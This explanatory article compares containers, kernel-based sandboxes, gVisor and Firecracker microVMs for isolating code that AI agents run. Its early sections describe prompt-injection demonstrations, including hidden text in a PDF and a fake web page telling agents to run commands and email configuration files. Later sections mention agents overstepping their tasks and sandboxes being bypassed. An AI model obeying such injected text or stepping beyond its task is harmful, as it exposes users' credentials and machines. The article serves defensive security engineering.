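# MicroVM isolation for AI agents compared with containers

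## Processes, containers, virtual machines and agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. A program around the model, called the harness, sends it text and carries out its requests, such as fetching a page, editing a file or running a command. According to Browserbase, a company that runs web browsers for agents, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex are built to use a full computer, with a command line, a package manager and a writable disk. That computer often also holds valuable information, such as its owner's passwords or other customers' data, so operators isolate the code that an agent runs.

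Containers and microVMs are two common boundaries for isolating agents. A container is a group of ordinary processes with a restricted view of the machine. Those processes still depend on the machine's kernel, the privileged core of its operating system. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, memory and disk. People who build agent systems disagree about which one an agent needs, and some think neither is enough. They disagree partly about engineering and partly about how dangerous the code agents run is.

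### Why an agent's code is untrusted

An agent's code can do harm even when its user is honest, because the model sometimes makes mistakes. An ordinary application runs code that a programmer wrote and a colleague reviewed, whereas an agent may write a new program for each task and run it seconds later. *MicroVMs vs. containers for running AI-generated code*, by the cloud company Vercel, gives the example of a customer-support product whose model writes a script to group the records in an uploaded file. If the script runs inside the product's main server process, it has all of that process's permissions, possibly including access to the database, even though the task doesn't require them. Vercel sells microVMs and so has an interest in this argument, but any boundary limits the damage from a faulty program to what the program can reach.

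Text from someone other than the user can also steer the model. A model receives its user's instructions and the material it works on as one run of text, and current models enforce no security boundary between the two, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). An attacker who can add text to a web page, a file or a code repository can try to pass it off as instructions, which security researchers call prompt injection.

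For a harmless demonstration in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave Claude and Codex a PDF algebra quiz with five printed questions and asked for worked answers. The PDF's text also contained a sixth problem that was invisible on the page. Both assistants recognised something odd about the document but solved the extra problem anyway. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, planted six instructions in a fake council page about bin collections, including requests to run a command and to email configuration files to an outside address. Four of the six reached the model as ordinary page text, because text-extraction software ignores the styling that hides words from human readers.

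Models sometimes, but not always, ignore the malicious instructions they read. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reported a test in which a researcher asked Claude Code to summarise a web page, and the page caused it to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time. This was the highest rate in the test and may not be typical. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, replied that the behaviour was working as designed. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the NCSC's experts think developers may never fully remove the weakness and advise them to reduce the damage an attack can do. An isolation boundary does this by limiting what the resulting code can access, although the model remains as easy to fool as before.

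Programmers and agents also download packages, ready-made pieces of software, instead of writing their own. In August 2026 a worm, a program that copies itself, spread through npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. Microsoft counted more than 400 affected packages from unrelated publishers. A government advisory, CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026), reported over 1,300 compromised versions and 2 billion combined downloads a month. The download figure measures how widely people use the packages and gives little indication of how many machines the worm infected. The security firm StepSecurity (2026) found that the malicious code ran automatically during installation, so a victim did not have to use the package. According to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, the worm then took cloud credentials,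 SSH keys (which open a login to other machines) and publishing tokens, and used the tokens to infect more packages.

Human developers faced the same worm, but an agent can install a package with nobody watching, and it inherits the privileges of the developer who started it (Trent, 2026, *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*). The usual threat model for agents therefore treats any code they run as possibly hostile, even when the user and the task are trustworthy. The reach of such code depends first of all on the kernel.

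### The kernel and the process

A kernel controls a computer's memory, files, devices and running programs. To use a disk or a network card, an ordinary program must make a system call, which is a request that the kernel checks and then carries out or rejects. The Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* describes the system call as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". Linux has more than 400 system calls by Browserbase's count, for jobs such as opening a file, sending data or starting a program. Programmers rarely write one directly. A line of Python, for example, calls a library function, and the library makes the system call.

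Programs read and write memory too often to make a request to the kernel each time, so the kernel sets the rules in advance and the processor applies them. Every address a program uses is virtual, and the processor translates it into a physical address on each access using page tables (*Concepts overview*, Linux kernel documentation). The kernel maintains these tables, which cover memory in blocks called pages, and gives each process (a running program) its own set. Two processes can therefore use the same virtual address and reach different physical memory. If a process's tables contain no entry for a page, the process has no address for reading it.

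Memory isolation protects one process's memory from accidental or hostile access by another, but it protects little else when both processes belong to the same user. According to the Linux manual page *capabilities(7)*, Linux checks an unprivileged process's permissions mainly by its user and group IDs. A script that an agent starts under a developer's account therefore passes the same checks as the developer's text editor. The script can read the developer's SSH keys, change source code, delete personal photos and use the same network connection.

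The memory boundary between processes has an exception for debuggers, which have to inspect running programs. Under Linux's classic rules, a process may attach to most other processes of the same user and examine their memory. *Yama*, in the Linux kernel documentation, explains that an attacker who compromises a chat program can therefore extract credentials from the browser or a login session. With Yama, an optional kernel module, an administrator can limit debugging to a process's own descendants, limit it to privileged processes, or forbid it entirely. None of these settings changes which files the script can open.

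### What makes a container

Linux has no single feature called a container. A program such as Docker assembles one from several kernel features that also exist separately.

Namespaces determine what a process can see. According to *namespaces(7)* in the Linux manual pages, a namespace wraps a system-wide resource so that the processes inside appear to have their own copy. Linux has eight types. The most important for an agent cover mount points (which file systems are present, and where), process IDs, network devices and ports, and user and group IDs. The others cover the hostname, certain channels between processes, the system clocks and the control group directory. A process in its own process-ID namespace cannot refer by ID to processes outside it, and a process in its own mount namespace has no path to the developer's home directory unless whoever configured the container added one.

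Control groups limit the resources a process can use. Heo (2015) explains in *Control Group v2* that every process belongs to exactly one group in a tree, and that a limit on one group also applies to every group below it. The processor limit is a pair of numbers, a quota and a period, both in microseconds. A setting of 50,000 and 100,000 lets the group run for 50 milliseconds in every 100, or half of one processor. Other settings cap memory and the rate of disk traffic. A container has none of these limits until someone sets them, and Heo acknowledges that the accounting of memory is "not completely water-tight".

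Capabilities restrict what a process may ask the kernel to do. In traditional Unix, processes run by the superuser, root, bypassed every permission check, while all other processes were subject to them. Linux has since divided root's power into about forty capabilities, so a container can, for instance, be allowed to use low-numbered network ports but not to load new code into the kernel or reset the clock. One capability, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, covers so many operations that the Linux manual pages call it "the new root", and granting it to a container removes much of the protection gained by dividing root's power.

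Seccomp filters the system calls a process makes. The process installs a filter, a small program that the kernel runs before each call, and depending on the result the kernel allows the call, returns an error or kills the process. Child processes inherit the filter. The filter can examine a call's number and the plain values passed with it, but it cannot follow a pointer into memory, where a file's name is stored. It can therefore stop a program from opening any file, but not from opening one particular file by name. "System call filtering isn't a sandbox", according to *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, in the Linux kernel documentation. Filtering is meant to reduce how much of the kernel a program can reach, and other mechanisms have to control where data may go.

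Each of these features is a rule that the host's kernel applies to the requests it receives, so a flaw in that kernel can undermine the separation between all the containers on the machine. The container image, which is the bundle of files and installed software a container starts from, plays no part in this separation.

### What a virtual machine adds

The system inside a virtual machine, called the guest, boots its own kernel, which handles system calls from the guest's programs. The hypervisor (KVM on Linux) uses processor features to isolate the guest from the host, the physical machine's own system. A virtual machine monitor (VMM) runs as a process on the host, sets up the guest's memory and emulates its disk and network card. QEMU, an older VMM, traditionally emulates a complete PC, while Firecracker, which Amazon wrote for microVMs, emulates only a few devices. An attacker who takes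 control of the guest's kernel still has to cross the boundary to the host, although Vercel cautions that the virtualization software can have flaws of its own. Containers that run inside the same virtual machine share the guest's kernel, so moving several containers to a rented cloud machine does not give each of them a separate kernel.

### One file, written three ways

Suppose an agent runs a short Python script that creates a file, result.txt, and writes a number into it. To do this, Python makes system calls, mainly one to open the file and one to write to it.

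If the script is a plain process, the host's kernel handles both calls. It looks up the path in the machine's ordinary file system and compares the script's user ID with the permissions on the directory. If the check succeeds, the kernel copies the data into the page cache, the memory where Linux keeps file contents, and the script continues. The kernel later writes the changed page to disk.

Put the same script in a container and the host's kernel still answers both calls, with more work on the way. It runs the seccomp filter first, which lets the calls pass, since hardly any program can do without them. It then looks up the path within the container's mount namespace, so that /work/result.txt may lie somewhere quite different on the host's disk, and checks the script's user ID and capabilities. The data goes into the host's page cache as before, except that the host's kernel now counts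 it against the control group's memory limit. The host's kernel also performs the final write to disk. (A user-space kernel such as gVisor changes this route, because an ordinary program answers most system calls in place of the host's kernel.)

In a virtual machine, the guest's kernel handles the script's system calls. It looks up the path in the guest's file system, checks the guest's user IDs and copies the data into the guest's page cache. The script then continues, though the host's kernel has not yet handled any request to write a file. Later, the guest's kernel writes the page to its virtual disk by placing a request in a queue in memory that the VMM can also read. According to Browserbase, Firecracker's VMM responds with an ordinary system call that writes to a file on the host. The host's kernel checks the VMM's permissions because the VMM, not the script, made that call. The call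 gives only a position within a disk image, since the name result.txt exists only inside the guest.

The table below compares two agents' programs that run side by side on one physical machine, assuming a typical configuration of each arrangement.

| | Two processes of one user | Two containers | Two virtual machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Both use the host's kernel | Both use the host's kernel | Each has its own guest kernel; both VMMs use the host's kernel |
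| Memory management | Separate page tables, one kernel that maintains them, one page cache | The same, with a limit for each control group | Each guest kernel manages its own memory and page cache; the host's kernel and hypervisor allot the physical memory |
| Disk | The same files, with the same permissions | Separate views of the file system, usually on one host disk; any directory mounted in both is common to both | Separate virtual disks, often stored as files on one host disk |
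| Network | The same addresses, ports and network code | Separate addresses and ports, the same network code in the host's kernel | Separate network code in each guest; traffic leaves through the host's network |
| Processor | The same physical processors, usually without a limit | The same physical processors, with a limit if the operator sets one | The same physical processors, unless the operator reserves some for each machine |

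## The case for sandboxes that rely on the host's kernel

People who favour sandboxes that rely on the host's kernel argue that the kernel's controls, if configured well, are enough for many agents. A developer who runs an agent on a laptop mainly wants to stop it from damaging unrelated files and from sending private data to strangers. A sandbox can enforce both limits, so the developer may have little use for a virtual machine. The sandbox also starts almost as fast as an ordinary command, runs tools the developer has already installed, and leaves the agent's processes visible to the machine's security software.

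Anthropic has explained why it chose sandboxes of this kind for Claude Code and the chat service claude.ai, but it doesn't recommend them for everyone. In its guide to secure deployment, Anthropic writes that "not every deployment needs maximum security", and contrasts a developer on a laptop with a company that processes many customers' data on the same infrastructure.

### From approval prompts to a sandbox

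Claude Code started with a simpler defence, which let it read files freely but required the user's approval to change a file, run a shell command or use the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, gives two reasons for this design. A coding agent is of limited use without access to its user's files, command line and network. The typical user of Claude Code is also a developer, who can read a shell command and judge whether it is safe.

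Users approved about 93% of the prompts. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic found that people paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them, and that this fatigue appeared within weeks. Experienced users let the agent act without approval about twice as often as new users did, and they also interrupted it more often in the middle of a task. They had largely stopped checking each step and instead intervened when the agent went off course. Anthropic expects this approach to work less well as agents write more ambitious commands and as people run several agents at once.

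Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox in which its agent can run most commands without approval. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that permission prompts fell by 84% in use inside the company. This figure measures how often the agent interrupts people, but it doesn't show how many attacks the sandbox stops or whether people judge the remaining prompts more carefully.

Anthropic also offers a mode in which a second model reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. Anthropic reports that this reviewer blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands but misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task. With a sandbox, the kernel applies the same limits to every command, so the protection doesn't depend on a person or model judging each one.

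### What bubblewrap and Seatbelt allow

On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox uses bubblewrap, a small program that starts a command inside new namespaces. Containers use the same kernel feature, but bubblewrap needs neither a container image nor root privileges. On macOS, the sandbox uses Seatbelt, a framework built into the operating system that restricts what a process may do. On both systems, the limits also apply to any processes the command starts.

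The table gives the default rules in Anthropic's current documentation, and the main ways to change them.

| | Default | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | The whole computer, apart from a few directories | Block chosen files, or most personal files outside the working directories |
| Writes | The working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added | Add more paths, though certain settings files stay blocked |
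| Network | No direct connection; a proxy passes traffic to approved hosts only, and the list starts empty | Approve a host when a command first needs it, or list hosts in advance |

Suppose the Python script that writes result.txt runs in this sandbox. If the file belongs in the project directory, the host's kernel opens and writes it as usual. If the script tries to change a file elsewhere in the developer's home directory, the kernel returns an error. The script can still read the developer's SSH key, because the default rules leave credential files readable.

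Sending the key to a stranger is harder. On Linux, the command runs in its own network namespace, with no connection to the developer's network. Traffic can leave only through a proxy that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the requested hostname against a list of approved ones, and if it isn't there, the command waits for a decision, usually from the user. On macOS, Seatbelt has much the same effect by blocking outside connections except the one to the proxy.

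The default settings thus depend on the network rules to protect files that the file rules leave readable. Anthropic argues that neither set of rules works without the other. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out whatever it can read, and an agent that could write anywhere could alter the system to give itself network access. The sandbox also blocks changes to Claude Code's own settings, shell startup files and Git hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically), even in the project directory, because other programs would later load those files outside the sandbox.

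A developer who wants more protection can block reads of the SSH directory or hide an access token. If the token is hidden, the command receives a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real token only in requests to approved hosts. The command can then use a service without holding the token.

Much depends on configuration. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Even when it is turned on, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox if bubblewrap is missing, and if a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside, often after asking the user. Settings can forbid both, and an administrator can enforce them across an organisation. The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's built-in file tools follow separate permission rules, while hooks and local tool servers, which connect the agent to other software, run with the user's full access. A developer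 can sandbox all of these by starting Claude Code inside Anthropic's *sandbox runtime*, which applies bubblewrap or Seatbelt to the whole program. Anthropic still calls the runtime a beta research preview.

The sandbox's own code can also have bugs. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes one, since fixed, in which the runtime did not properly enforce its network limits if the policy listed no allowed domains. Anyone who had left the list empty to block all connections would have had less protection than they expected. In September 2026, TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reported a test of four agent sandboxes, including Claude Code's and two of TNG's own, against six kinds of attack. None blocked every attack, though TNG judged all four better than no sandbox. Anthropic's documentation says its sandbox reduces risk but is "not a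 complete isolation boundary".

### How gVisor answers a system call

Bubblewrap and Seatbelt restrict what a program can do through the host's kernel, but the program still calls that kernel directly. gVisor, an open-source project that started at Google, puts another kernel between the program and the host's kernel. Google Cloud's *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF* (2026) announced Google's donation of gVisor to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body.

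gVisor runs as an ordinary program on the host's kernel but behaves like Linux to the agent's code. Its main component, the Sentry, reimplements Linux's system calls, memory management, file systems and network code. The developers wrote it in Go, which prevents most of the memory errors that cause many kernel flaws. According to gVisor's introduction for security researchers, the Sentry never passes a program's system call through to the host, so a program can't use any Linux feature that the Sentry lacks.

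gVisor first has to intercept the call. Bogomolov (2023), in *Releasing Systrap*, describes the method that is now the default. Before the agent's program runs, gVisor installs a very strict seccomp filter. When the program tries to make a system call, the filter stops it, and the host's kernel sends the program a signal instead of carrying out the call. The signal starts a short piece of gVisor's code inside the program's process. This code writes the details of the call into a block of memory that the Sentry can also read, and notifies the Sentry. The Sentry then works out the answer, and the program continues as if Linux had replied.

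Filters and signals take time, so gVisor has a shortcut on x86 processors. Once it recognises the usual pair of instructions for a system call, it can replace them with a jump to its own code. Later calls from that point in the program reach the Sentry without a signal.

How much the Sentry relies on the host depends on the system call. If a program requests its own process ID, the Sentry looks it up in a table it keeps for the sandbox, without using the host's kernel. If one program waits for data from another in the same sandbox, the Sentry moves the data itself but may call the host to pause and wake the programs.

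Writing result.txt takes more steps if the file is in a directory on the host. In the basic design, the Sentry can't open host files, so a companion process called the Gofer, which has slightly more access, opens the file and passes the Sentry a file descriptor, a reference to that one open file. The Sentry then writes the data through the descriptor. The host's kernel eventually handles a write, as it does for a virtual machine's disk, but the Sentry makes the call, and the agent's program can't choose its exact arguments.

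gVisor's *Security Model* lists what the Sentry may do on the host. It may communicate with the Gofer, exchange packets with a virtual network device, and make a small set of system calls for tasks such as timers, synchronisation and closing files. Unless the operator's configuration permits it, the Sentry can't open files or create network sockets on the host. An attacker who took over the Sentry would therefore still need a flaw in the host's kernel, and would have to reach it through those few calls. gVisor's developers add that the two kernels have no code in common, so a single bug is unlikely to affect both. This is an argument from the design, and measurements of how much host code gVisor still causes to run can test it.

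The design does not stop the agent's code from reading or changing anything the operator has made available inside the sandbox. gVisor relies on the host for protection against side channels, and on control groups to stop one sandbox from using up the machine's memory or processor time.

### Why claude.ai uses gVisor

In claude.ai, Claude runs the code it writes in a gVisor container on isolated infrastructure at Anthropic. The container's file system lasts only for the session, and the agent cannot access files on the user's computer. These limits make the agent somewhat less useful, which is usually acceptable in a chat service but would defeat the purpose of Claude Code.

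Claude Code and claude.ai also face different threats. Claude Code's sandbox protects a developer's machine from an agent that the developer started. On claude.ai, Anthropic has to protect its own servers from code that any user's conversation may produce, and keep customers' data separate. Its staff can't practically approve each command, so the isolation has to work without supervision.

Anthropic trusted gVisor and seccomp with that job because capable attackers had been testing them since long before today's agents existed. Its engineers could then spend most of their review on the newer parts around them, such as network configuration and the login system between internal services. Anthropic says its later experience confirmed this choice, because gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors held across its products, and the part that failed was a network proxy it had written itself.

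That record supports choosing mature software over new software, but not gVisor over virtual machines, since the hypervisors also held. It is also one company's account of its own incidents, and it can't include failures that no one noticed.

Anthropic concludes that the isolation should depend on how well the user can supervise the agent. It gave Claude Cowork a virtual machine instead of a sandbox that relies on the host's kernel, because Cowork is meant for office workers, who may not be able to judge a shell command.

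### Speed, existing tools and inspection

A bubblewrap or Seatbelt sandbox has no operating system to boot, so commands start with little delay. An agent may run hundreds of short commands in an hour, and even a small wait before each one would add up. gVisor also avoids starting a full guest system. *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* says that gVisor sandboxes start in milliseconds and return unused memory to the host, so each machine can hold more of them. gVisor's default method of intercepting system calls doesn't need the processor's virtualization features, so it also works on cloud machines that are themselves virtual machines. gVisor's *Platform Guide* recommends another method, which uses KVM, mainly for physical machines.

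gVisor has a price in speed once the program is running. Anthropic puts the overhead at about zero for pure computation, because a calculation makes no system calls. Simple system calls take about twice as long, and programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower. Installing packages and compiling code both involve many small files, so a coding agent could notice the difference more than an agent that mainly does arithmetic.

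Existing tools mostly work in both designs. In Claude Code's sandbox, the agent uses the compilers and libraries already on the developer's machine, and common download tools such as npm and curl work once the user approves a host. Docker doesn't work inside this sandbox, and most database programs can't connect from it because they don't use the sandbox's proxy, which is the only route out. A developer can exempt a command from the sandbox, and it then runs with the developer's full access.

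gVisor fits into the software that companies already use to manage containers. One example is Agent Sandbox, an extension for running agents on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers across many machines. An operator who has installed gVisor can turn it on there by adding a single field to the description of a workload.

In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) ran three common agent harnesses in separate gVisor sandboxes, along with a chat server for the agents to talk on, Chrome, and language models that used the machine's graphics processors. They also ran Docker inside gVisor so that one agent could start its own containers. They admit that the arrangement makes no practical sense, and they had to assign fixed network addresses to one group of containers because the group's usual way of finding addresses didn't work. Both develop gVisor, so they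 had reason to show it at its best. Still, their demonstration is good evidence that current agents can run on gVisor, though it didn't test security.

An agent's commands are easier to inspect when they run as ordinary processes on the host, because a company's security software can watch them like any other program. Anthropic has also published the sandbox runtime's source code, so outsiders can check how the boundary works. A virtual machine hides this activity. When companies evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams asked why their software couldn't monitor activity inside it, and Anthropic could offer event logs to collect afterwards but no live view.

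gVisor lies somewhere between the two. A list of the host's processes doesn't show the programs inside a gVisor sandbox, because the Sentry keeps its own process table. To make up for this, gVisor can send a stream of events from the sandbox to a separate threat-detection system. An operator has to set that up, but it reports on the agent's programs while they run.

### The objection from kernel flaws

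The main objection to this view is that one serious flaw in the host's kernel could expose every container on the machine. gVisor's developers raise this objection to ordinary containers, warning that code confined only by the kernel's own security features is "only one system call away from host compromise". Bubblewrap and Seatbelt have the same weakness, which Anthropic acknowledges in its deployment guide. Supporters of host-kernel sandboxes have three replies.

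One way to reduce the risk of sharing the host's kernel is to filter system calls, so that programs can reach less of it. Docker's default filter blocks about 44 calls, according to Anthropic. Linux has more than 400, so roughly nine-tenths remain open. An operator can block many more for a program with few, known needs, such as one that only runs short calculations. Strict filtering is poorly suited to a general coding agent, which may install almost any package, because nobody can list in advance the calls it will need. gVisor's developers argue that a filter loose enough for most programs has to expose most of the kernel, and that some individual calls, such as the general-purpose device call ioctl, already expose much of it.

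A user-space kernel such as gVisor suits agents like that better, since it needs no list for each program. An attacker needs two flaws instead of one, and the operator keeps most of the convenience of containers. Anthropic's guide rates the strength of both gVisor and virtual machines as "excellent (with correct setup)". According to the guide, virtual machines aren't automatically more secure, because their protection depends on the hypervisor and the code that emulates devices. gVisor's developers likewise decline to call it more or less secure than a virtual machine.

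An operator can also give each tenant a separate host. A kernel flaw still lets code escape its container, but the code can reach only that tenant's data. A developer's laptop is already a single-tenant host, although the developer may have a lot to lose on it. In a cloud, the separate host will often be a rented virtual machine. People who make this argument therefore accept part of the case for virtual machines, and disagree mainly about whether each tenant or each agent needs one.

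Attackers may also not often bother with a kernel flaw. In the two cases that Anthropic says taught it the most, a staged attack on an employee and a weakness that outside researchers reported, the data left through a connection the agent had permission to use, so neither required a break in the kernel. An attacker who can get what they want by misleading the model has little reason to use a rare and valuable exploit on one laptop. They have more reason to when a single flaw would open a server full of different customers' work, so the argument for relying on the host's kernel alone is much weaker there.

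### Work that belongs in a virtual machine

Anthropic recommends a virtual machine when an organisation's security policy requires a separate kernel for the agent, or when no sandbox on the host meets its compliance rules. It says gVisor's extra isolation is often worth the overhead for companies that serve many tenants or process untrusted content, and it names a separate virtual machine as the other way to get kernel-level isolation.

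Unattended agents also need more than the shell sandbox. Anthropic offers a setting that lets Claude Code act without asking first, and tells users to enable it only inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime, so that the boundary also covers the agent's file tools and hooks. Any of the three will do, so leaving an agent unattended doesn't by itself require a second kernel. However, Anthropic uses virtual machines for the coding sessions it hosts in its own cloud.

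Some software needs a real Linux kernel to itself. For example, an agent that develops kernel modules can't test them on gVisor, which doesn't run Linux's own kernel code. An ordinary container could load them only if the operator gave it control over the host's kernel. Even someone who prefers containers for everyday work would give that agent a virtual machine.

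## The case for one microVM per agent

Some engineers would give every agent its own kernel, not just the few agents that develop kernel modules. A model chooses an agent's code at run time, so nobody can vouch for the code beforehand. These engineers think such code should never make requests to a kernel that other tenants depend on. Tenants are customers or users who share machines but whose data the operator must keep separate.

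Amazon Web Services (AWS) reached a similar view before today's agents existed. Its Lambda service runs small programs, called functions, that customers upload. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) explains that Lambda originally put each function in a container and each customer in a separate virtual machine, so functions could share a kernel only if they belonged to the same customer.

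AWS found it hard to pack functions efficiently into fixed-size virtual machines. Containers also forced it to choose between safety and compatibility, because blocking any system call may break somebody's program. A trivial Linux program needs about 15 different calls, but a typical Ubuntu Linux installation needed 224. Giving each function its own kernel removed this trade-off, because the guest kernel can offer every Linux feature in a design that already assumes hostile code may take that kernel over.

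AWS began moving Lambda to microVMs in 2018, with each one reserved for a single function. Agache and colleagues report only minor problems, even though the code came from hundreds of thousands of customers. This is good evidence that ordinary software runs unchanged in a microVM, but little evidence of how well the boundary resists an attack.

Coding agents have the same need for compatibility, since they may install almost anything. Operators also have a reason to separate two coding agents that work for the same customer. One may read a malicious web page, and if both share a kernel, a kernel flaw could let the attack spread to the other.

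In June 2026, AWS launched Lambda MicroVMs, which its announcement, *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control*, describes as a place to run code that users or AI generate. Each session gets its own virtual machine. InfoQ (2026) considers this much stronger than a container for companies that run millions of AI-written programs a day, and writes that an escape in one session "cannot reach another session or the host". That is true only if the virtualization software has no flaw that an attacker can use. Microsoft's Azure also uses virtual machines, but Google's Agent Sandbox uses gVisor and Cloudflare's sandboxes are containers.

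### How the processor keeps two kernels apart

Processors have long had two levels of privilege, a lower one for programs and a higher one for the kernel. A system call switches the processor from the lower level to the higher one. Processors with virtualization features, such as Intel's VT-x, add a separate guest mode with the same two levels. When a program in a virtual machine makes a system call, the processor switches to the guest's kernel without involving the host's.

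To start a guest on Linux, the VMM calls KVM, the hypervisor built into the host's kernel. KVM loads the guest's register values and puts the processor into guest mode. The guest's instructions then run directly on the processor until something happens that the guest isn't allowed to handle alone. The processor then saves the guest's state and returns control to KVM. This is called a VM exit. KVM handles the event itself or passes it to the VMM, and the guest resumes.

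The table shows what typically causes an exit on an Intel processor.

| Event in the guest | Does the processor leave guest mode? | What handles it |
|---|---|---|
| A program does arithmetic | No | The processor |
| A program makes a system call | No | The guest's kernel |
| The guest's kernel changes its own page tables | No | The guest's kernel |
| The guest requests a description of the processor | Yes | KVM, with values that the VMM chose |
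| The guest uses an address that belongs to an emulated device | Yes | KVM, often with the VMM |
| The guest has nothing to do | Usually | KVM, which frees the processor for other work |
| A timer or device on the physical machine needs attention | Yes | The host's kernel |

An agent's script can therefore open files, start programs and create network sockets while calling only the guest's kernel. Some of that work reaches the host as disk or network traffic, but in a much simpler form. Agache and colleagues see this as the main security benefit of virtualization, because the critical boundary depends on hardware and a comparatively small amount of software. KVM alone, though, had about 120,000 lines of code when they wrote, and it runs with the full privileges of the host's kernel.

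### Two translations for each memory address

The processor translates a program's addresses with one set of page tables on an ordinary Linux system and two in a virtual machine. The guest's page tables translate a program's address into one that the guest treats as physical. A second set, which the hypervisor maintains and the guest can't access, translates that into a location in the machine's memory.

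Suppose two guests on one machine each have 512 megabytes of memory, divided into 131,072 pages of 4 kilobytes. Each guest's kernel numbers its own pages from 0 to 131,071, so both may use a page 5,000. The second set of tables might map the first guest's page 5,000 to physical page 900,000 and the second guest's to physical page 1,250,000.

If hostile code takes over the first guest's kernel, it can write any number into that guest's page tables, but the processor still applies the second translation. No number up to 131,071 leads to the other guest's memory. Any larger number has no entry in the second set of tables, so the processor exits to KVM without reading anything. On a machine that runs containers, code that took over the kernel would control the only set of tables and could reach every container's memory.

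This separation depends on the hypervisor filling in the second set of tables correctly. Some hosts save memory by letting two guests share one physical page when its contents are identical. Agache and colleagues advise public cloud operators to turn this off, because small timing differences can reveal something about another guest's memory even when a guest can't read it directly.

The double translation also adds work for the processor. The guest's tables usually have four levels, and the processor has to translate the location of each level before reading it. A lookup that needs 4 memory reads on an ordinary system can need up to 24 in a virtual machine. Processors keep recent translations in a cache, so most accesses don't need these reads.

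### A disk made of numbered blocks

A container usually has access to part of the host's file system. A microVM instead gets a block device, a virtual disk made up of numbered sectors, usually 512 bytes each. The guest can read or write a sector by its number. File names, directories and permissions exist only in the file system that the guest's kernel builds on top of the sectors.

Firecracker's designers gave guests block devices instead of direct access to host directories for security reasons. File systems are large and complicated, and a guest that can only read and write blocks can't send requests to most of the host's file system code.

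Agents often need the same starting files, such as an operating system, compilers and common libraries, and their microVMs can share one copy. In one common arrangement, each guest has a read-only base image that it shares with other guests and a small writable disk of its own. The guest's kernel presents the two as a single file system. An agent reads unchanged files, such as libraries, from the base image. When it edits a file from that image, such as a settings file, the kernel copies the file to the writable disk and changes the copy, so other agents still see the original.

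A hundred agents that share a 2-gigabyte base image and each store 100 megabytes of private changes need about 12 gigabytes of storage, compared with at least 200 if each had a full copy. The operator can undo everything an agent did to its disk by deleting that agent's private changes.

The VMM runs outside the guest and blocks writes to the base image, so even a guest with a hostile kernel can't alter the files that other guests read. But reading shared files can still leak a little information through timing. Agache and colleagues therefore recommend that machines in a public cloud avoid sharing files, so an operator may want a separate copy of the base image for each tenant.

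### Why Firecracker replaced QEMU

Firecracker is the best-known VMM for microVMs. AWS wrote it for Lambda and for Fargate, its service for running containers, and released it as open source in 2018. It replaces QEMU but still uses KVM, so the processor and the host's kernel isolate guests the same way under either program.

QEMU can imitate many kinds of computer, including old ones, and emulates more than 40 devices, among them USB controllers, sound cards and displays. A program that groups the records in a spreadsheet needs none of these devices. Each one is emulated by code on the host that processes input from the guest, and a bug in that code may let a hostile guest escape the virtual machine.

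As Agache and colleagues described it in 2020, Firecracker emulated only a network card, disks, a serial port for text output and part of an old keyboard controller. The keyboard code took fewer than 50 lines and the disk code about 1,400. The whole program had about 50,000 lines, compared with over 1.4 million in QEMU. Its developers wrote it in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. They started from crosvm, the VMM in Google's Chrome OS, and began by removing features, including support for USB, graphics processors and sharing host directories.

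These line counts are only a rough guide to security, since a short program can have a serious bug and few virtual machines use all of QEMU. They also leave out code that both designs need. Firecracker relies on Linux to share out processor time and memory, and to move disk and network traffic. Its developers thought mature parts of Linux would be better than anything they could write quickly, and AWS's operators already knew how to manage them. The developers acknowledge that this choice increases the amount of code they have to trust.

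Firecracker's 2020 design omitted several features to keep it small. It had no BIOS (the built-in software that starts a PC), couldn't start Windows, and couldn't move a running machine to another host. But it started a Linux guest in about an eighth of a second, and a service that creates machines on demand needs fast startup more than broad hardware support.

### From the agent's file to the host's disk

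The script that writes result.txt shows how these parts work together. When the script finishes, the guest's kernel has the new data in its own memory but has not yet saved it to the virtual disk. The steps below assume that the file's contents fit in one 4-kilobyte page, which the guest's file system has put at sector 80,000.

1. The guest's kernel writes a request into a queue in the guest's memory. The request gives the operation (a write), the first sector (80,000), the location of the data and its length. The format comes from virtio, an open standard for virtual devices.
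2. The kernel then writes to a special address to announce the request. That address belongs to the emulated disk, so the processor leaves guest mode. KVM notifies Firecracker, and the guest can carry on with other work.
3. Firecracker reads the request. It doesn't trust the guest, so it checks that the data lies in the guest's own memory and that the sectors lie within the disk.
4. If the operator has set a limit on disk traffic, Firecracker checks whether the guest has used up its allowance. If it has, the request waits.
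5. Firecracker works out the position in the disk image, which is 80,000 × 512 = 40,960,000 bytes from the start. It makes an ordinary system call to write 4,096 bytes there.
6. The host's kernel checks Firecracker's permissions, copies the data into its own page cache and later writes it to the physical disk.
7. Firecracker marks the request as complete and signals the guest, whose kernel records that the page is safely stored.

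The guest controls the sector number and the data, so it can write anything to its own disk. It can't name a file on the host or choose which system call Firecracker makes. To do either, a hostile guest would have to find a mistake in the way Firecracker reads and checks the request.

### The jailer

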